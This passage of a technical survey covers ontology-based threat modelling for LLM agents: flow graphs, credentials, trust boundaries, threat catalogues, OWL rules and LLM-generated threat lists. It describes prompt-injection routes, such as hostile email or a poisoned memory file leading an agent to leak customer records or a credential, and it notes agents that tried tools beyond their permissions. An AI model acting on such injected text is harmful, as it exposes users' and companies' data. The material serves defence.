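Edges can connect an agent to its prompt, model, tools and memory; a guard to an agent or tool; and one agent to another.

ACFG, the control-flow graph, shows where execution can pass. Wang and colleagues derive it from a set of triples:

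T ⊆ A × (G ∪ {⊥}) × (A ∪ C)

Each triple consists of an agent, a guard and a target, which is either a tool or another agent. A ⊥ in the middle position means no guard applies. An unguarded triple (a, ⊥, t) produces one edge, a → t. A guarded triple (a, g, t) produces two, a → g and g → t, so the path from agent to target passes through the guard.

ADFG, the data-flow graph, has six kinds of directed edge. A prompt feeds an agent (I → A). An agent passes arguments to a tool (A → C), and the tool returns results (C → A). Agents send each other messages (A → A), and they write to memory (A → S) and read from it (S → A).

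In the example, the user asks the program to search for recent updates and notify Alice by email. ResearchAgent has the search tool and can hand over to OpsAgent, which has the mail tool. A setting on the mail tool requires approval for every message. The control-flow triples are:

1. (ResearchAgent, ⊥, WebSearch)
2. (ResearchAgent, ⊥, OpsAgent)
3. (OpsAgent, ApprovalPolicy, SendEmail)

The data edges form a longer path, WebSearch → ResearchAgent → OpsAgent → SendEmail. Text from a web page can end up in an outgoing message, even though the agent that searches the web has no mail tool and the agent that sends mail never searches the web. A reviewer who looked at either agent's tools alone would miss the connection. In the control graph, however, the only route to SendEmail passes through the approval policy.

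The graph is an over-approximation. It includes every behaviour the design permits, many of which never occur, so it cannot be used to predict whether ResearchAgent will hand over on a given day.

Converting triples of caller, guard and target into edges adds a few routes that the design does not permit. Suppose one approval policy guards both an accounts agent's payment tool and a support agent's mail tool. The edges then include a route from the support agent through the policy to the payment tool, though neither triple contains that route. A query can rule it out by checking the data graph, where the support agent passes no arguments to the payment tool. An ontology that treats each call as an individual avoids the problem by keeping the caller, guard and target together.

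For the office assistant, the graph has eight nodes: one agent, one prompt, one model, four tools and one memory. It has 22 edges: seven component edges, four control edges and 11 data edges. Wang and colleagues have no node type for credentials, and none of the edges shows that the two mail tools share a token or that the query tool can read customer records but not change them.

### What a credential has to record

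One option is to store permissions as attributes of other nodes. *MAP-Graph* (2026), which traces how information passes between cooperating agents, treats permission scope this way. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows an identity to be either a node or an attribute. Attributes work poorly when tools share a credential. If each of the assistant's mail tools has the attribute "mailbox access", a reviewer cannot tell whether they hold one token or two. If they share one, anyone who steals it can both read and send mail, and revoking it disables both tools.

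A credential class makes the sharing of credentials explicit. For example, the ontology could record that every salesperson's assistant uses the same database account, that the account's password never expires, and that the mailbox token is short-lived but renewable.

| Property | Mailbox token | Database password |
|---|---|---|
| Whose authority | The employee's | The company's, through one account for all assistants |
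| Scopes | Read mail; send mail to anyone | Read all customer records |
| Tools that act with it | Read mail, send mail | Query customer records |
| Lifetime | Short, but renewable | Until somebody changes it |

The first row is needed because an agent acts for someone else. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) arrange the parties in five layers: the user, the organisation that operates the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the services that carry out the calls. They want every action to be traceable to a person and to stay within what that person delegated. The shared database account makes this difficult because the database receives the same account name for every employee's request, so it cannot apply different limits to different employees.

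A simple permission graph can lose the same information. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives user A an arrow to calendar A but none to calendar B, and gives the agent its own arrows so that it can act for logged-in users. An agent that serves both users needs arrows to both calendars, but those arrows do not show that it may open calendar B only for user B. If each user has a separate credential, the ontology can connect the call to the credential and the credential to the user.

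Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, combine several identities in one request. They are engineers at Microsoft, where their system controls agents that help to run a cloud provider's network. Each operation carries the token of the person who delegated the work, the agent's own identity and the circumstances, such as the incident that triggered it. The agent gets only what all three allow:

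effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ what the circumstances allow

An agent that works for an administrator does not gain all of the administrator's powers. However, the administrator must have an active session, which is awkward if something breaks at night.

Sub-agents need identities too. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes giving each agent an identity separate from the user or parent agent that started it, with permissions suited to its task. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent then doesn't automatically gain the parent's authority. These identities and permissions are difficult to capture in advance, since an agent can request permissions for a new sub-agent at run time.

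Scopes are often too coarse to describe a task. Surapani and colleagues cite the OAuth scope "email.send", which specifies neither the recipients nor the permitted content. Malik and colleagues control access by platform, tool, function, parameter and the circumstances of the call. They found parameter-level control essential even for reading, because an agent that can query any device could map the entire network. An ontology should record what the credential technically allows. If the assistant's token places no limit on recipients, a threat rule should treat every email address as a possible destination, even if the prompt tells the assistant to write only to customers.

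Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject tokens meant for other servers and forbids it from passing a client's token on to another service. If the server needs to call the mail provider, it obtains a second token. Sending one message may therefore involve two credentials in succession, and the ontology must represent both because the second may allow more than the first. The rules don't separate tools on the same server, so the assistant's two mail tools can still share a token.

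A tool may also reach a credential that nobody gave it. *MalTool* notes that agents commonly keep credentials in a configuration file on the user's device, and that an installed tool inherits the agent's access to the file system. The assistant's web tool needs no credential, but a malicious version of it could read the database password from the disk. The *acts with* relation alone would miss this access, but an ontology can show it with a *reads* relation between the tool and the file.

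Some tools have no credential because their operators never required one. The Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers and found that 3,233, about 41 per cent, exposed their tools without any authentication. Another 29 per cent relied on fixed tokens or keys, and 30 per cent used OAuth. One server let anyone who could connect search more than 5,000 internal company records, including customers' names and home or business addresses. An ontology should state that such a tool is open to all rather than just omit the credential.

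The last row of the table concerns time. The MCP document recommends short-lived tokens, which limit the damage from a leak, but agents may work for hours or days. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision of MCP explains how clients can request refresh tokens, which renew access when a token expires. It also tells clients that request more permissions partway through a task to keep the scopes they requested earlier. Permissions can therefore accumulate, and a threat model written before the agent runs should include the widest set of permissions the agent could reach.

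An agent can also keep a credential after the design that somebody approved has changed. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that has permission to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments. This can happen without anyone deploying new code, so they recommend a new approval whenever the set of tools changes. In an ontology, adding a *may call* fact lets the reasoner derive which credentials the agent can now use, and somebody can then compare them with the original approval.

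### Where the trust boundaries go

Surapani and colleagues distinguish a graph of authority, which records who delegated what to whom, from a graph of information, which records where content came from and where it can go. An employee's mailbox belongs in both, because the assistant has permission to use it and strangers can put text into it. An architect who considers only authority might draw no boundary between the assistant and the mailbox.

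Two recent systems place their boundaries differently because they defend against different people. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) is designed to stop agents from giving outside services more personal information than those services need. In the paper's opening example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist's office at a named cancer hospital, and the agent sends the hospital's name and full address to a weather service that needs only the city. With ordinary instructions, 81 to 88 per cent of the tool calls by three models from 2024 contained private details that the tool did not need.

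Li and Xu divide the agent's work into user input, reasoning, preparation of a tool call, execution of the call and delegation to another agent. They place three trust boundaries between these stages. The boundary between user and agent is trusted because the user chose the agent. The boundary between agent and tool is semi-trusted because another company may run the tool and keep the data. Trust varies at the boundary between agents because the user agreed only to the first agent's practices.

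They also assign each tool an exposure number: 0.2 for a tool on the user's device, 0.5 for one from the same provider, 0.8 for one from an outside company under a data agreement and 1.0 for one from an outside company without an agreement. The privacy cost of a call is the total sensitivity of its unnecessary details multiplied by this number. In the weather query, the hospital's name has a sensitivity of 4, and the street address and postcode have 3 each. The total is 10 if the weather service is an outside company without a data agreement, and 2 if the tool runs on the user's device. Most data flow diagrams treat a boundary as present or absent, but an ontology could use such a number to rank the flows that cross it.

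The design of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, concerns attackers who try to make the agent do something harmful. It has three layers:

- The context layer holds the text the model works from, including prompts, tool descriptions, documents, memory and messages from other agents.
- The harness layer is the surrounding software, which assembles that text and carries out tool calls.
- The host layer contains what an attacker would want to reach, such as files, credentials, running processes and outside destinations.

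A check in the harness determines whether someone with authority has permitted a call and whether the data in the call may go to its destination. Zhang and colleagues illustrate why both matter with an agent that follows a maintenance guide. One step in the guide is to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a public internet address record. Reading files and updating such records are routine tasks, but the value is actually a server's credential, and an outsider can read the record.

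Authority in AGATE comes only from the operator's settings or from an approval event that the host program reports. In one test, a memory file contains a statement that the user has approved certain refunds indefinitely. The statement is text in the context layer, so it grants no authority. A real approval applies to one session and one exact set of parameters, and by default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses, so it is much narrower than a credential. An ontology should treat the two as separate classes, since a mail tool may hold a valid token and still lack approval for a particular message.

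| Event | ToolMinimize | AGATE |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes a request | Crosses a trusted boundary | Enters the context layer; the text itself grants no authority |
| The agent calls a tool | Crosses a semi-trusted boundary | Passes through the harness, which checks authority and data |
| A tool returns a result | Crosses no listed boundary | Enters the context layer as a possible carrier of an attack |
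| Another agent sends a message | Not listed; only delegation outwards is | Enters the context layer, with no authority |

The difference in the third row matters most for prompt injection, which Li and Xu leave out of scope. Their boundaries apply to data going out to a recipient, but the calendar attack on Gemini began with data coming in. An ontology for agents therefore needs a flow in each direction between an agent and a tool, with a boundary on each flow.

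The first row matters when an employer runs the agent. Zhang and colleagues allow for the user being the attacker, such as a salesperson who asks the assistant to mail out the whole customer list. When people run their own agents, there is no boundary between user and operator because they are the same person.

### The boundary inside the context window

A trust boundary is most useful where software can check what crosses it. For example, the harness can inspect a call to the mail server and refuse it. Software has no equivalent place to make such a check inside the context window, the text that the model receives at each step. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data, puts the trust boundary at the component that assembles this text. That component joins high-privilege material, such as the user's instructions, and low-privilege material, such as search results, into one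 sequence.

Developers can put markers around search results and tell the model to treat the marked text as data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider this helpful but note that it does not provide cryptographic separation. The markers are more text for the model to interpret, so an architect who draws a boundary through the context window assumes a protection the system does not have.

It is safer to draw boundaries on both sides of the model. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, puts one where outside content enters the context and another where the model's output reaches anything that can execute it. The survey treats the incoming content as hostile and the model as an untrusted generator of code. Its trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise would undermine the whole system, nevertheless includes the model's weights, the system prompt, and the system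 that stores and issues credentials. These positions are compatible because an operator must keep attackers from altering the model, but an unaltered model can still produce a harmful call after reading a hostile email.

An ontology can represent the model as mixing all its inputs, so that every output is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy input. Once the assistant has read a stranger's email, its later web requests, database queries, messages and notes are all suspect. The assistant may reread those notes weeks later in a session that doesn't include the email, so the ontology should treat the notes file as an untrusted source, even though only the assistant writes to it.

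This is another over-approximation, because most emails contain no attack and a model does not always act on those that do. Systems that label each piece of data while the agent runs can be more selective. But before the agent runs, nobody knows which emails it will read, and an ontology built on the assumption that the model can separate instructions from data would omit the most important threats.

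Guards belong on the output side, between the model's choice and its effect. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes agent software built around this distinction, in which the model proposes an action and the host program decides whether to carry it out. An approval step that the harness enforces is a guard, but a request in the prompt to "always ask before sending" is not, because it works only if the model follows it. An ontology should put such requests in the prompt class and reserve the guard class for enforced controls. Otherwise, it will list defences that an attacker can get the agent to ignore.

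### Agents and playbooks

The classes so far describe what an agent can reach but not how predictable it is. Malik and colleagues make predictability an attribute of the actor. Their actors include people, agents, ordinary services and playbooks, which are workflows that engineers write in advance as a fixed sequence of steps. Other engineers review, test and approve playbooks before use.

| Actor | Behaviour | Permission to make changes | Basis for trust |
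|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Not classified | Full, subject to access rules | Login and training |
| Agent | Can vary on identical input | None on core systems or network devices | Delegation from a person |
| Service | Deterministic | Limited | Code review |
| Playbook | Deterministic | Limited | Written in advance and tested |

An agent that diagnoses a fault on a network device cannot repair it directly. It requests a suitable playbook, which holds the permission to make the change. Agents can write to some less critical systems, such as those that collect measurements.

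Whether an actor is deterministic affects which facts an ontology can include. An engineer can list the calls a playbook makes and their order, but for an agent only the *may call* relation is available. An expert can use this distinction to write a rule that flags any unpredictable actor with direct access to a tool that changes a critical system, but does not flag a reviewed playbook with the same tool.

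The system ran for eight months with more than 20 agents and 60 playbooks. Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised changes, and the system blocked all 47 privilege-escalation attempts it detected. They also observed that agents regularly tried to call tools outside their permitted set because the models hallucinated abilities. The study had no comparison group of agents with direct write access, so it does not separate the effect of the playbooks from that of the other controls.

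*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proposes a stricter separation. A designer writes an ontology of the task and derives roles from it. Each role specifies the processes an agent performs and the part of the data it may see. No agent can change the data directly, because a coordinating component makes all changes.

A playbook performs the same steps every time, but its safety still depends on its inputs, because the agent decides when to run it and on what. A hostile message could lead an agent to run a legitimate restart procedure on the wrong device. Malik and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting a playbook's parameters and when it can run, for example by allowing changes to at most ten devices and only during an active incident. They acknowledge that their policies do not fully handle cases where one agent's output becomes another's input.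 In an ontology, "deterministic" should therefore describe only the playbook's steps, and applying the label should not change the trust level of its inputs.

The office assistant could use the same arrangement. The company could replace the general tool for sending mail with a playbook that answers delivery questions. The playbook would look up an order, fill in a fixed template and send the result to the address in the customer's record. An attacker might still trigger an unwanted delivery notice by email, but could not choose its recipient or wording. The company would also have to replace the shared mailbox token with two, one that lets the assistant read mail and another that lets only the playbook send it.

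## Where do the threats and the rules come from?

A reasoner combines statements that people have entered, so an architect could describe the office assistant completely in the vocabulary for agents and still get an empty list of threats. If no axiom mentions poisoned memory, the reasoner will not list that threat, however detailed the description of the notes file is.

Experts can take threats from the catalogues of attacks and weaknesses that security organisations publish. De Rosa and colleagues, for instance, filled ThreMA with entries from one such catalogue, CAPEC. But the entries are written in prose for human readers, so somebody has to decide which arrangements of components each entry applies to before a reasoner can use it.

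### The catalogues

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification), CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) and ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems. OWASP publishes a guide to threats against agents and a separate top-ten list. MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, is a framework for finding threats layer by layer.

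| Catalogue | Subject | Organising principle | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPEC | Software in general | Method of attack | CAPEC-212, Functionality Misuse |
| CWE | Software in general | Mistake in design or code | CWE-20, Improper Input Validation |
| ATLAS | AI systems | What the attacker wants to achieve at each stage | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| OWASP agentic threats guide | Agents | Feature of the agent that the attack exploits | T2, Tool Misuse |
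| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Agents | Importance | ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| MAESTRO | Agents and their surroundings | Layer of the architecture | Layer 3, agent frameworks |

Some of these principles are closer to a threat rule than others. Many CWE entries describe mistakes in code, which a data flow diagram doesn't show and which may not exist yet when the architect draws it. An ATLAS entry can be closer to a rule. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) groups its techniques under 16 tactics, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. Each technique also has platform labels, such as Generative AI or Agentic AI, and a maturity label (Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized). The exfiltration technique in the table is labelled Realized, the highest level. In this technique, an attacker gets an agent to put confidential information into the parameters of a tool, such as the text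 of an email or a field in a customer record. The entry specifies a kind of component, a tool that can write, and two ways to exploit it, prompt injection and a malicious tool, all of which a rule could use.

MITRE is also writing code that acts out attacks. According to MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026), the initial scenarios include prompt injection against companies' chatbots. A team could use such code to check whether a threat on its list works against its own system.

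OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17, and arranges them under six yes-or-no questions. One question is whether the agent relies on stored memory to make decisions. If it does, the reader should consider memory poisoning and cascading hallucinations, in which a false statement spreads as the agent rereads it or passes it on. These questions work much like rules, but each applies to the whole agent. A yes to the question about tools raises six threats, including unexpected code execution, even if the agent's only tool reads the weather forecast. The guide also omits general threats that OWASP covers elsewhere, so a rule set built from it alone would miss an unencrypted database connection.

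The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, is a selection of the most important risks. OWASP (2025) compiled it over more than a year with input from over 100 contributors, and a review board with members from bodies such as the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated it. The ten entries, as listed by the AI security company Giskard (2025), run from Agent Goal Hijack to Rogue Agents. Two threats in the longer guide, resource overload and repudiation, have no entry of their own, so an author who used only the Top 10 might write no rules for them.

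MAESTRO divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, observability, compliance and the wider ecosystem of agents. Leath and Huang (2026) argue in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that the most dangerous attacks cross several layers, for example when hostile text leads the model to make a harmful tool call. It is hard to tell which threats apply from a layer alone, so a playbook for using the framework adds a matrix that matches layers to threats, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The matrix resembles the STRIDE table of threats to processes, stores and flows, with layers in place of those elements.

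### Joining the catalogues

An ontology can draw on several catalogues. *Towards automation of threat modeling based on a semantic model* (Brazhuk, 2021) combines CAPEC, CWE, ATT&CK and part of CVE in OWL. ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of techniques used against ordinary computer systems, and CVE is a register of vulnerabilities in particular products. The catalogues are already cross-referenced, so an analyst should be able to start from a weakness in CWE, find the CAPEC attack patterns that exploit it and then look up the related ATT&CK techniques.

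The links were incomplete. ATT&CK contained 157 references to CAPEC, and CAPEC contained 148 to ATT&CK, although the two sets should describe the same pairs. Brazhuk declared the two relations to be inverses, and the reasoner merged them into 204 links, only 101 of which had appeared in both catalogues. The reasoner could not add links that were missing from both. Three quarters of the ATT&CK techniques and two thirds of the CWE weaknesses still had no link to CAPEC. When three developers tried the ontology on a container system, they asked about the top five weaknesses in CWE's public ranking, and only CWE-20 led to any technique.

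Brazhuk also converted catalogue data into rules automatically. ATT&CK records which observable events, such as process creation, help defenders detect each technique. Brazhuk reversed this relation, so when an architect labels a flow with an event, the reasoner attaches every technique that the event could reveal. This saves experts from writing conditions, but many of the rules are too broad. The label "command execution" brings in 242 techniques, and "process creation" brings in 196. After the developers spent an hour labelling their diagram, the reasoner found 87 techniques for one component and between one and six for each of the other four.

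Further labels can narrow the results, but some are also broad. For example, 391 techniques apply to Windows. The Agentic AI label in ATLAS would be similarly broad as a condition in a rule, because it separates agents from other systems but can't distinguish an agent that sends mail from one that only reads it.

Publishers also rename and renumber catalogue entries that rules already cite. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records that the ATLAS technique LLM Plugin Compromise became AI Agent Tool Invocation. Jedrzejewski and colleagues list LLM06, from OWASP's top ten for language-model applications, as Sensitive Information Disclosure, but in the 2025 edition LLM06 is Excessive Agency. OWASP has since published a 2026 edition. The MAESTRO playbook follows the first version of OWASP's agentic guide and numbers its own additions from T16 to T47, but the current version of the guide uses T16 and T17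 for threats of its own. An ontology can avoid such confusion by including the publisher and edition in each threat's identifier and stating separately which entries mean the same thing.

### From an entry to a rule

T2, the tool-misuse entry in OWASP's guide, covers attackers who use deceptive prompts or commands to make an agent abuse its tools within its permissions. In one scenario, an attacker tricks a booking system into reserving 500 seats instead of one. In another, a customer-service agent extracts valuable customer records and emails them out.

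A rule for this entry can use the agent vocabulary and treat each permitted call as an individual:

ExposedAgent ≡ Agent ⊓ ∃receivesFrom.UntrustedSource

MisuseCall ≡ PermittedCall ⊓ ∃hasCaller.ExposedAgent ⊓ ∃hasTarget.ActingTool

MisuseCall ⊑ ∃isAffectedBy.{toolMisuse}

An exposed agent is one that reads text from a source that strangers can write to. An acting tool is one that can send something out or change something. Under the rule, tool misuse affects any permitted call from an exposed agent to an acting tool. The office assistant reads a mailbox that strangers can write to and is permitted to call the tool that sends mail, so the reasoner derives that tool misuse affects that call.

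OWASP's entry contains none of these conditions in this form, so each required a decision. The condition about untrusted sources depends on who counts as an attacker. T2 requires an attacker, but the summary of ASI02 in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* also includes ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges, which can cause damage without an attack. Dropping the condition to follow ASI02 would make the rule match every agent with an acting tool. If the condition stays, the rule will miss an employee who abuses the assistant, unless the ontology also classes the employee's requests as untrusted.

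The choice of tools is just as open, because an attacker can misuse almost any tool. MITRE limits its exfiltration technique to tools that can write, which leaves out the assistant's web tool. But an attacker could get the assistant to request a page whose address contains a customer's name, and the website's owner would see the name in the request. To cover this case, the author has to class the web tool as an acting tool or write a separate rule for it.

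Hostile text may also reach a tool through more than one agent. The rule covers the earlier OpsAgent, which gets its work from the web-searching ResearchAgent, only if the author adds another axiom:

isHandedWorkBy ∘ receivesFrom ⊑ receivesFrom

An agent now counts as receiving text from all the sources of any agent that hands it work. This is a further over-approximation, since ResearchAgent might pass on only a date.

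The rule ignores guards, so it lists a call that needs human approval alongside one that doesn't. One reason to keep guarded calls on the list is that it is hard to prove a call is unguarded. Another is that a guarded call can still be exploited. T10 in OWASP's guide covers attackers who overwhelm human reviewers with requests until they approve things without proper scrutiny.

Finally, the two scenarios need different rules. An attacker needs no confidential data to reserve 500 seats, but does need it to leak customer records. A rule for leaks adds two conditions:

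LeakCall ≡ MisuseCall ⊓ ∃hasTarget.SendingTool ⊓ ∃hasCaller.(∃receivesFrom.ConfidentialSource)

Another expert could reasonably make different choices from the same entry. If the ontology records only that a rule "implements T2", a later reader won't know that the author considered the web tool and left it out.

### From a threat to a business activity

These rules attach threats to technical components, but a manager deciding whether to use an agent also needs to know how a threat would affect the work. *Towards Securing AI Integrated Business Processes* (Engelberg, Shaked and colleagues, 2026) connects technical threats to their effects on the work in a model of a recruitment process. The model uses Object-Process Methodology, a diagram language for objects, processes and their relations, so it is not an OWL ontology.

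Two activities in the process each require a security property. Receiving applications brings in outsiders, so the company's intellectual property must stay confidential. Selecting the top applications requires response integrity, meaning the selection is correct. The agent has a language model, a memory and an element that calls functions. The threat model connects these components to threats, and the threats to the properties they can violate.

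| Agent component | Threat | Property it can violate | Activity that requires the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Prompt injection | Response integrity | Selecting top applications |
| Language model | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidentiality of intellectual property | Receiving applications |

The example query is whether a particular type of agent is suitable for both activities. The reasoning mechanism would compare the properties the agent may violate with those each activity requires. The agent contains a language model, so it is exposed to prompt injection, which can violate response integrity. Selecting applications requires response integrity, so the agent should not do it alone. Engelberg and colleagues suggest that a person share the activity and verify the results.

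In OWL, a chain of relations could derive which properties an agent may violate:

hasPart ∘ isExposedTo ∘ canViolate ⊑ mayViolate

The remedy is harder to express. Engelberg and colleagues warn of a violation if the agent handles the selection exclusively, a condition that also needs a closed-world query. If the rule omits the word "exclusively", adding a human reviewer will not remove the conflict.

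The model also doesn't yet distinguish between language-model agents. It attaches both threats to the language model, so every agent that contains one gets the same two violations. Engelberg and colleagues mention using a different agent as another possible remedy, but the replacement would fail the same test unless it had no language model. More specific conditions would help, such as whether the agent reads text written by candidates and whether it can access the confidential hiring criteria.

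Engelberg and colleagues have so far demonstrated the reasoning on only one example. They have not yet automated it, and their modelling software offers little support for reasoning. They plan to add a complete list of threats and to interview experts about how useful the method is. The example does show what such a model could add to a technical threat list. A recruiter can act on "a candidate could influence the shortlist" more easily than on "prompt injection affects the language model", which is true of nearly every agent.

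### Can a language model supply the threats?

Writing rules takes experts' time, and a catalogue can include an attack only after someone has described it. A language model has learned from large amounts of text about security and software, so a team could instead give it a diagram of the system and ask it to list the threats.

Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) built *ASTRIDE*, a system that works from a picture of the diagram. It adds a category to STRIDE's six, labelled A, for attacks specific to AI agents. These include prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe tool invocation and reasoning subversion, in which an attacker distorts how the agent reasons about its task. The new category makes agent attacks hard to overlook, but it overlaps with the other six because they mostly describe what an attack achieves, while A describes the kind of system it exploits. For example, an injection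 that makes the office assistant leak customer records belongs under both A and information disclosure. An ontology can give a threat both labels, but a checklist that allows only one loses information.

ASTRIDE uses three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to analyse the diagram separately. Each outputs a list of threats, the components they affect and possible mitigations. OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss then reconciles the three lists into a final threat model.

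Bandara and colleagues fine-tuned the vision models, training existing models further for this task. They used about 1,200 synthetic diagrams, which software generated in a text format called Mermaid, with annotations listing the threats and mitigations. They used two thirds of the diagrams for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

The evaluation consists of loss curves and example outputs. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the annotations. The paper shows curves for one model, whose loss was up to three times higher on the validation diagrams than on the training diagrams. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. In one example, a model reported only prompt injection before fine-tuning, and afterwards added context poisoning and unsafe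 tool invocation. The additions are plausible, but they are also standard terms in ASTRIDE's vocabulary, so the model may have learned which terms to use more than how to find threats.

Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification, but they give no accuracy figure for the test diagrams and don't compare the results with a list of threats by human experts. The experiment does show that fine-tuning can be quick, since training took 27 minutes, and that it can produce more detailed answers in the required form.

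In the ThreMoLIA project, Jedrzejewski and colleagues want to give the model more than a diagram. Their design searches a company's requirements, architecture documents and earlier threat models for relevant material and adds it to the prompt. They expect difficulties here too, because too much material can obscure an important detail, and language models tend to favour text that other models wrote.

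The planned quality checks include metamorphic tests, which compare a program's outputs for related inputs when nobody knows the correct output. For example, a tester could add an unconnected printer to a diagram and check that the threats to the mail server stay the same. The software would combine the results into a health score. Jedrzejewski and colleagues found no agreed benchmark for threat models, so they plan to create one. In their only trial so far, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a description of a simple application and vague instructions. Its reply referred to ATLAS and OWASP's list, and included questions about which framework to follow and whether to model the whole system or one component.

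The MAESTRO playbook also includes instructions for a coding assistant, Claude Code, to work through a threat model with the user. The instructions require a check of the threat and mitigation numbers, which could catch invented or outdated ones. They tell the assistant to treat the code under examination as untrusted input, because an attacker could leave a comment in the code telling it to omit a threat.

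### A scanner for agent code

Leath and Huang built TITO (Threat In and Threat Out), a tool that detects threats by static analysis, without running the code or needing access to a language-model service. It looks for patterns such as model calls, tool lists, agent loops and memory, and maps the assets in the code and the flows between them. It then classifies threats by MAESTRO layer and by STRIDE-LM, a variant of STRIDE. Its map resembles a typed graph and is not an OWL ontology.

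Leath and Huang ran TITO on a representative assistant that could execute shell commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, TITO found 24 assets, 169 flows and nine threats. The most serious was an exposed OpenAI key, which an ordinary scanner would also catch. TITO also showed that the user's text reached the model, and the model's output reached the tools, without a permission check. Four of the other findings were unvalidated flows across a trust boundary.

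Nine threats are far easier to review than ThreMA's list of more than 1,000. But Leath and Huang do not compare their list with an expert's, so the scan doesn't show whether TITO selected the right nine. The length of TITO's output also varies. For one moderately complex agent, it generated 204 recommended mitigations.

TITO concentrates on MAESTRO's first three layers because those are visible in code. But Leath and Huang describe an attack that ends in Layer 4, where tools affect outside systems, and elsewhere place the agent's ability to execute actions in Layer 3. A reader can ignore the difference, but anyone writing a rule about cross-layer attacks would have to decide which layer tools belong to.

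Leath and Huang scanned dozens of agents and report that every agent with access to tools had critical findings. They attribute this to the architecture, because some path leads from the user's input to the tools. A warning that applies to every such agent can't help a team choose between agents, but changes in the warnings can still be useful. TITO can compare the threats before and after a change to the code, show the developer only the new ones and block the change if they are serious enough.

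### Repeatability, explanation and coverage

A comparison like TITO's works best if the same code always produces the same threats. Rules guarantee this, but a language model's answers can vary, so the developer would have to work out which differences come from changes in the code. Combining several models, as Bandara and colleagues do, may reduce the variation. A team could also save a list that an expert has reviewed and ask the model only about later changes. Two groups of engineers given the same diagram would probably produce different lists too, so the variation is a weaker reason to prefer a meeting of engineers than to prefer rules.

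A reasoner's explanations let an engineer trace every threat to particular facts and axioms. If the reasoner attaches tool misuse to the mail-sending call, the engineer can see that this depends on strangers being able to write to the mailbox, and can dispute the fact or the rule. But the derivation doesn't describe how an attack would unfold. A language model can write an attack scenario for the particular assistant and suggest a remedy, which may help a developer with no security training more than a chain of axioms would. However, even a convincing explanation may not reflect how the model arrived at the threat, so an engineer who finds an error can't simply correct one step and rerun the rest.

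The strongest case for language models is coverage. A rule set applies every rule to every component, including the fortieth similar server that a tired reviewer might skip, but it finds nothing outside its rules. A model can read a design document that nobody has translated into facts. It might flag that customers can see a field labelled "internal notes", and suggest a threat that no catalogue contains. Neither ASTRIDE nor ThreMoLIA has tested this ability against experts, and both used models far weaker than the best available at the end of 2026, so their results are a poor guide to what a current model would find. A fair test would give the same real systems to experts, a rule set and a current model, and count the genuine threats that each found and missed.

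Teams can also use a language model to write the rules. The model proposes an axiom, an expert reviews it once, and the reasoner applies it to every system. Xiong and colleagues' SecureGARD uses axioms that a model has proposed. The results are repeatable, and the expert doesn't have to review a new list for every system. But the reasoner also repeats any error the expert misses. If a model proposed the tool-misuse rule with MITRE's condition that the tool must be able to write, the axiom would be valid OWL and look sensible. The reasoner would then leave the web tool off the list for every assistant in the company.

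## What does a full enumeration look like for one agent?

The office assistant is an invented example, small enough to enumerate completely. The counts below are the numbers of attack routes its design leaves open, found by applying rules to its description rather than by attacking a real product. The rules ignore the model, which partly determines how often an attack along one of those routes would succeed.

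### The facts

The ABox starts with the four tools. A tool is an untrusted source if strangers can write what it returns, and a confidential source if it returns private data. It is an outward sink if an outsider may see what the assistant sends through it.

| Tool | Untrusted source | Confidential source | Outward sink | Changes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fetch web pages | Yes | No | Yes | No |
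| Query customer records | No | Yes | No | No |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Each of the seven "yes" answers becomes one fact, such as UntrustedSource(readMail). Another 11 facts describe how the parts connect. The assistant is an agent and the notes file is a memory. The assistant may call each of the four tools, and it reads and writes the notes. Both mail tools act with the mailbox token, and the query tool acts with the database password.

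The last seven facts concern permissions. The token permits reading mail and sending it. The password permits reading the records of the employee's own customers and of all other customers. Each of the three tools that use a credential needs only one of these permissions: reading mail, sending mail, or reading the records of the employee's own customers.

Filling in the table takes most of the judgement. Reading mail is in two columns because the mailbox holds private correspondence and anyone who knows the address can add to it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within bounds, divides a mail client more finely, treating contacts and drafts as trusted and received messages and attachments as untrusted. The office assistant has one tool for the whole mailbox, so everything in it counts as untrusted. Even with separate tools, any drafts the assistant wrote after reading a stranger's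 email should not be trusted.

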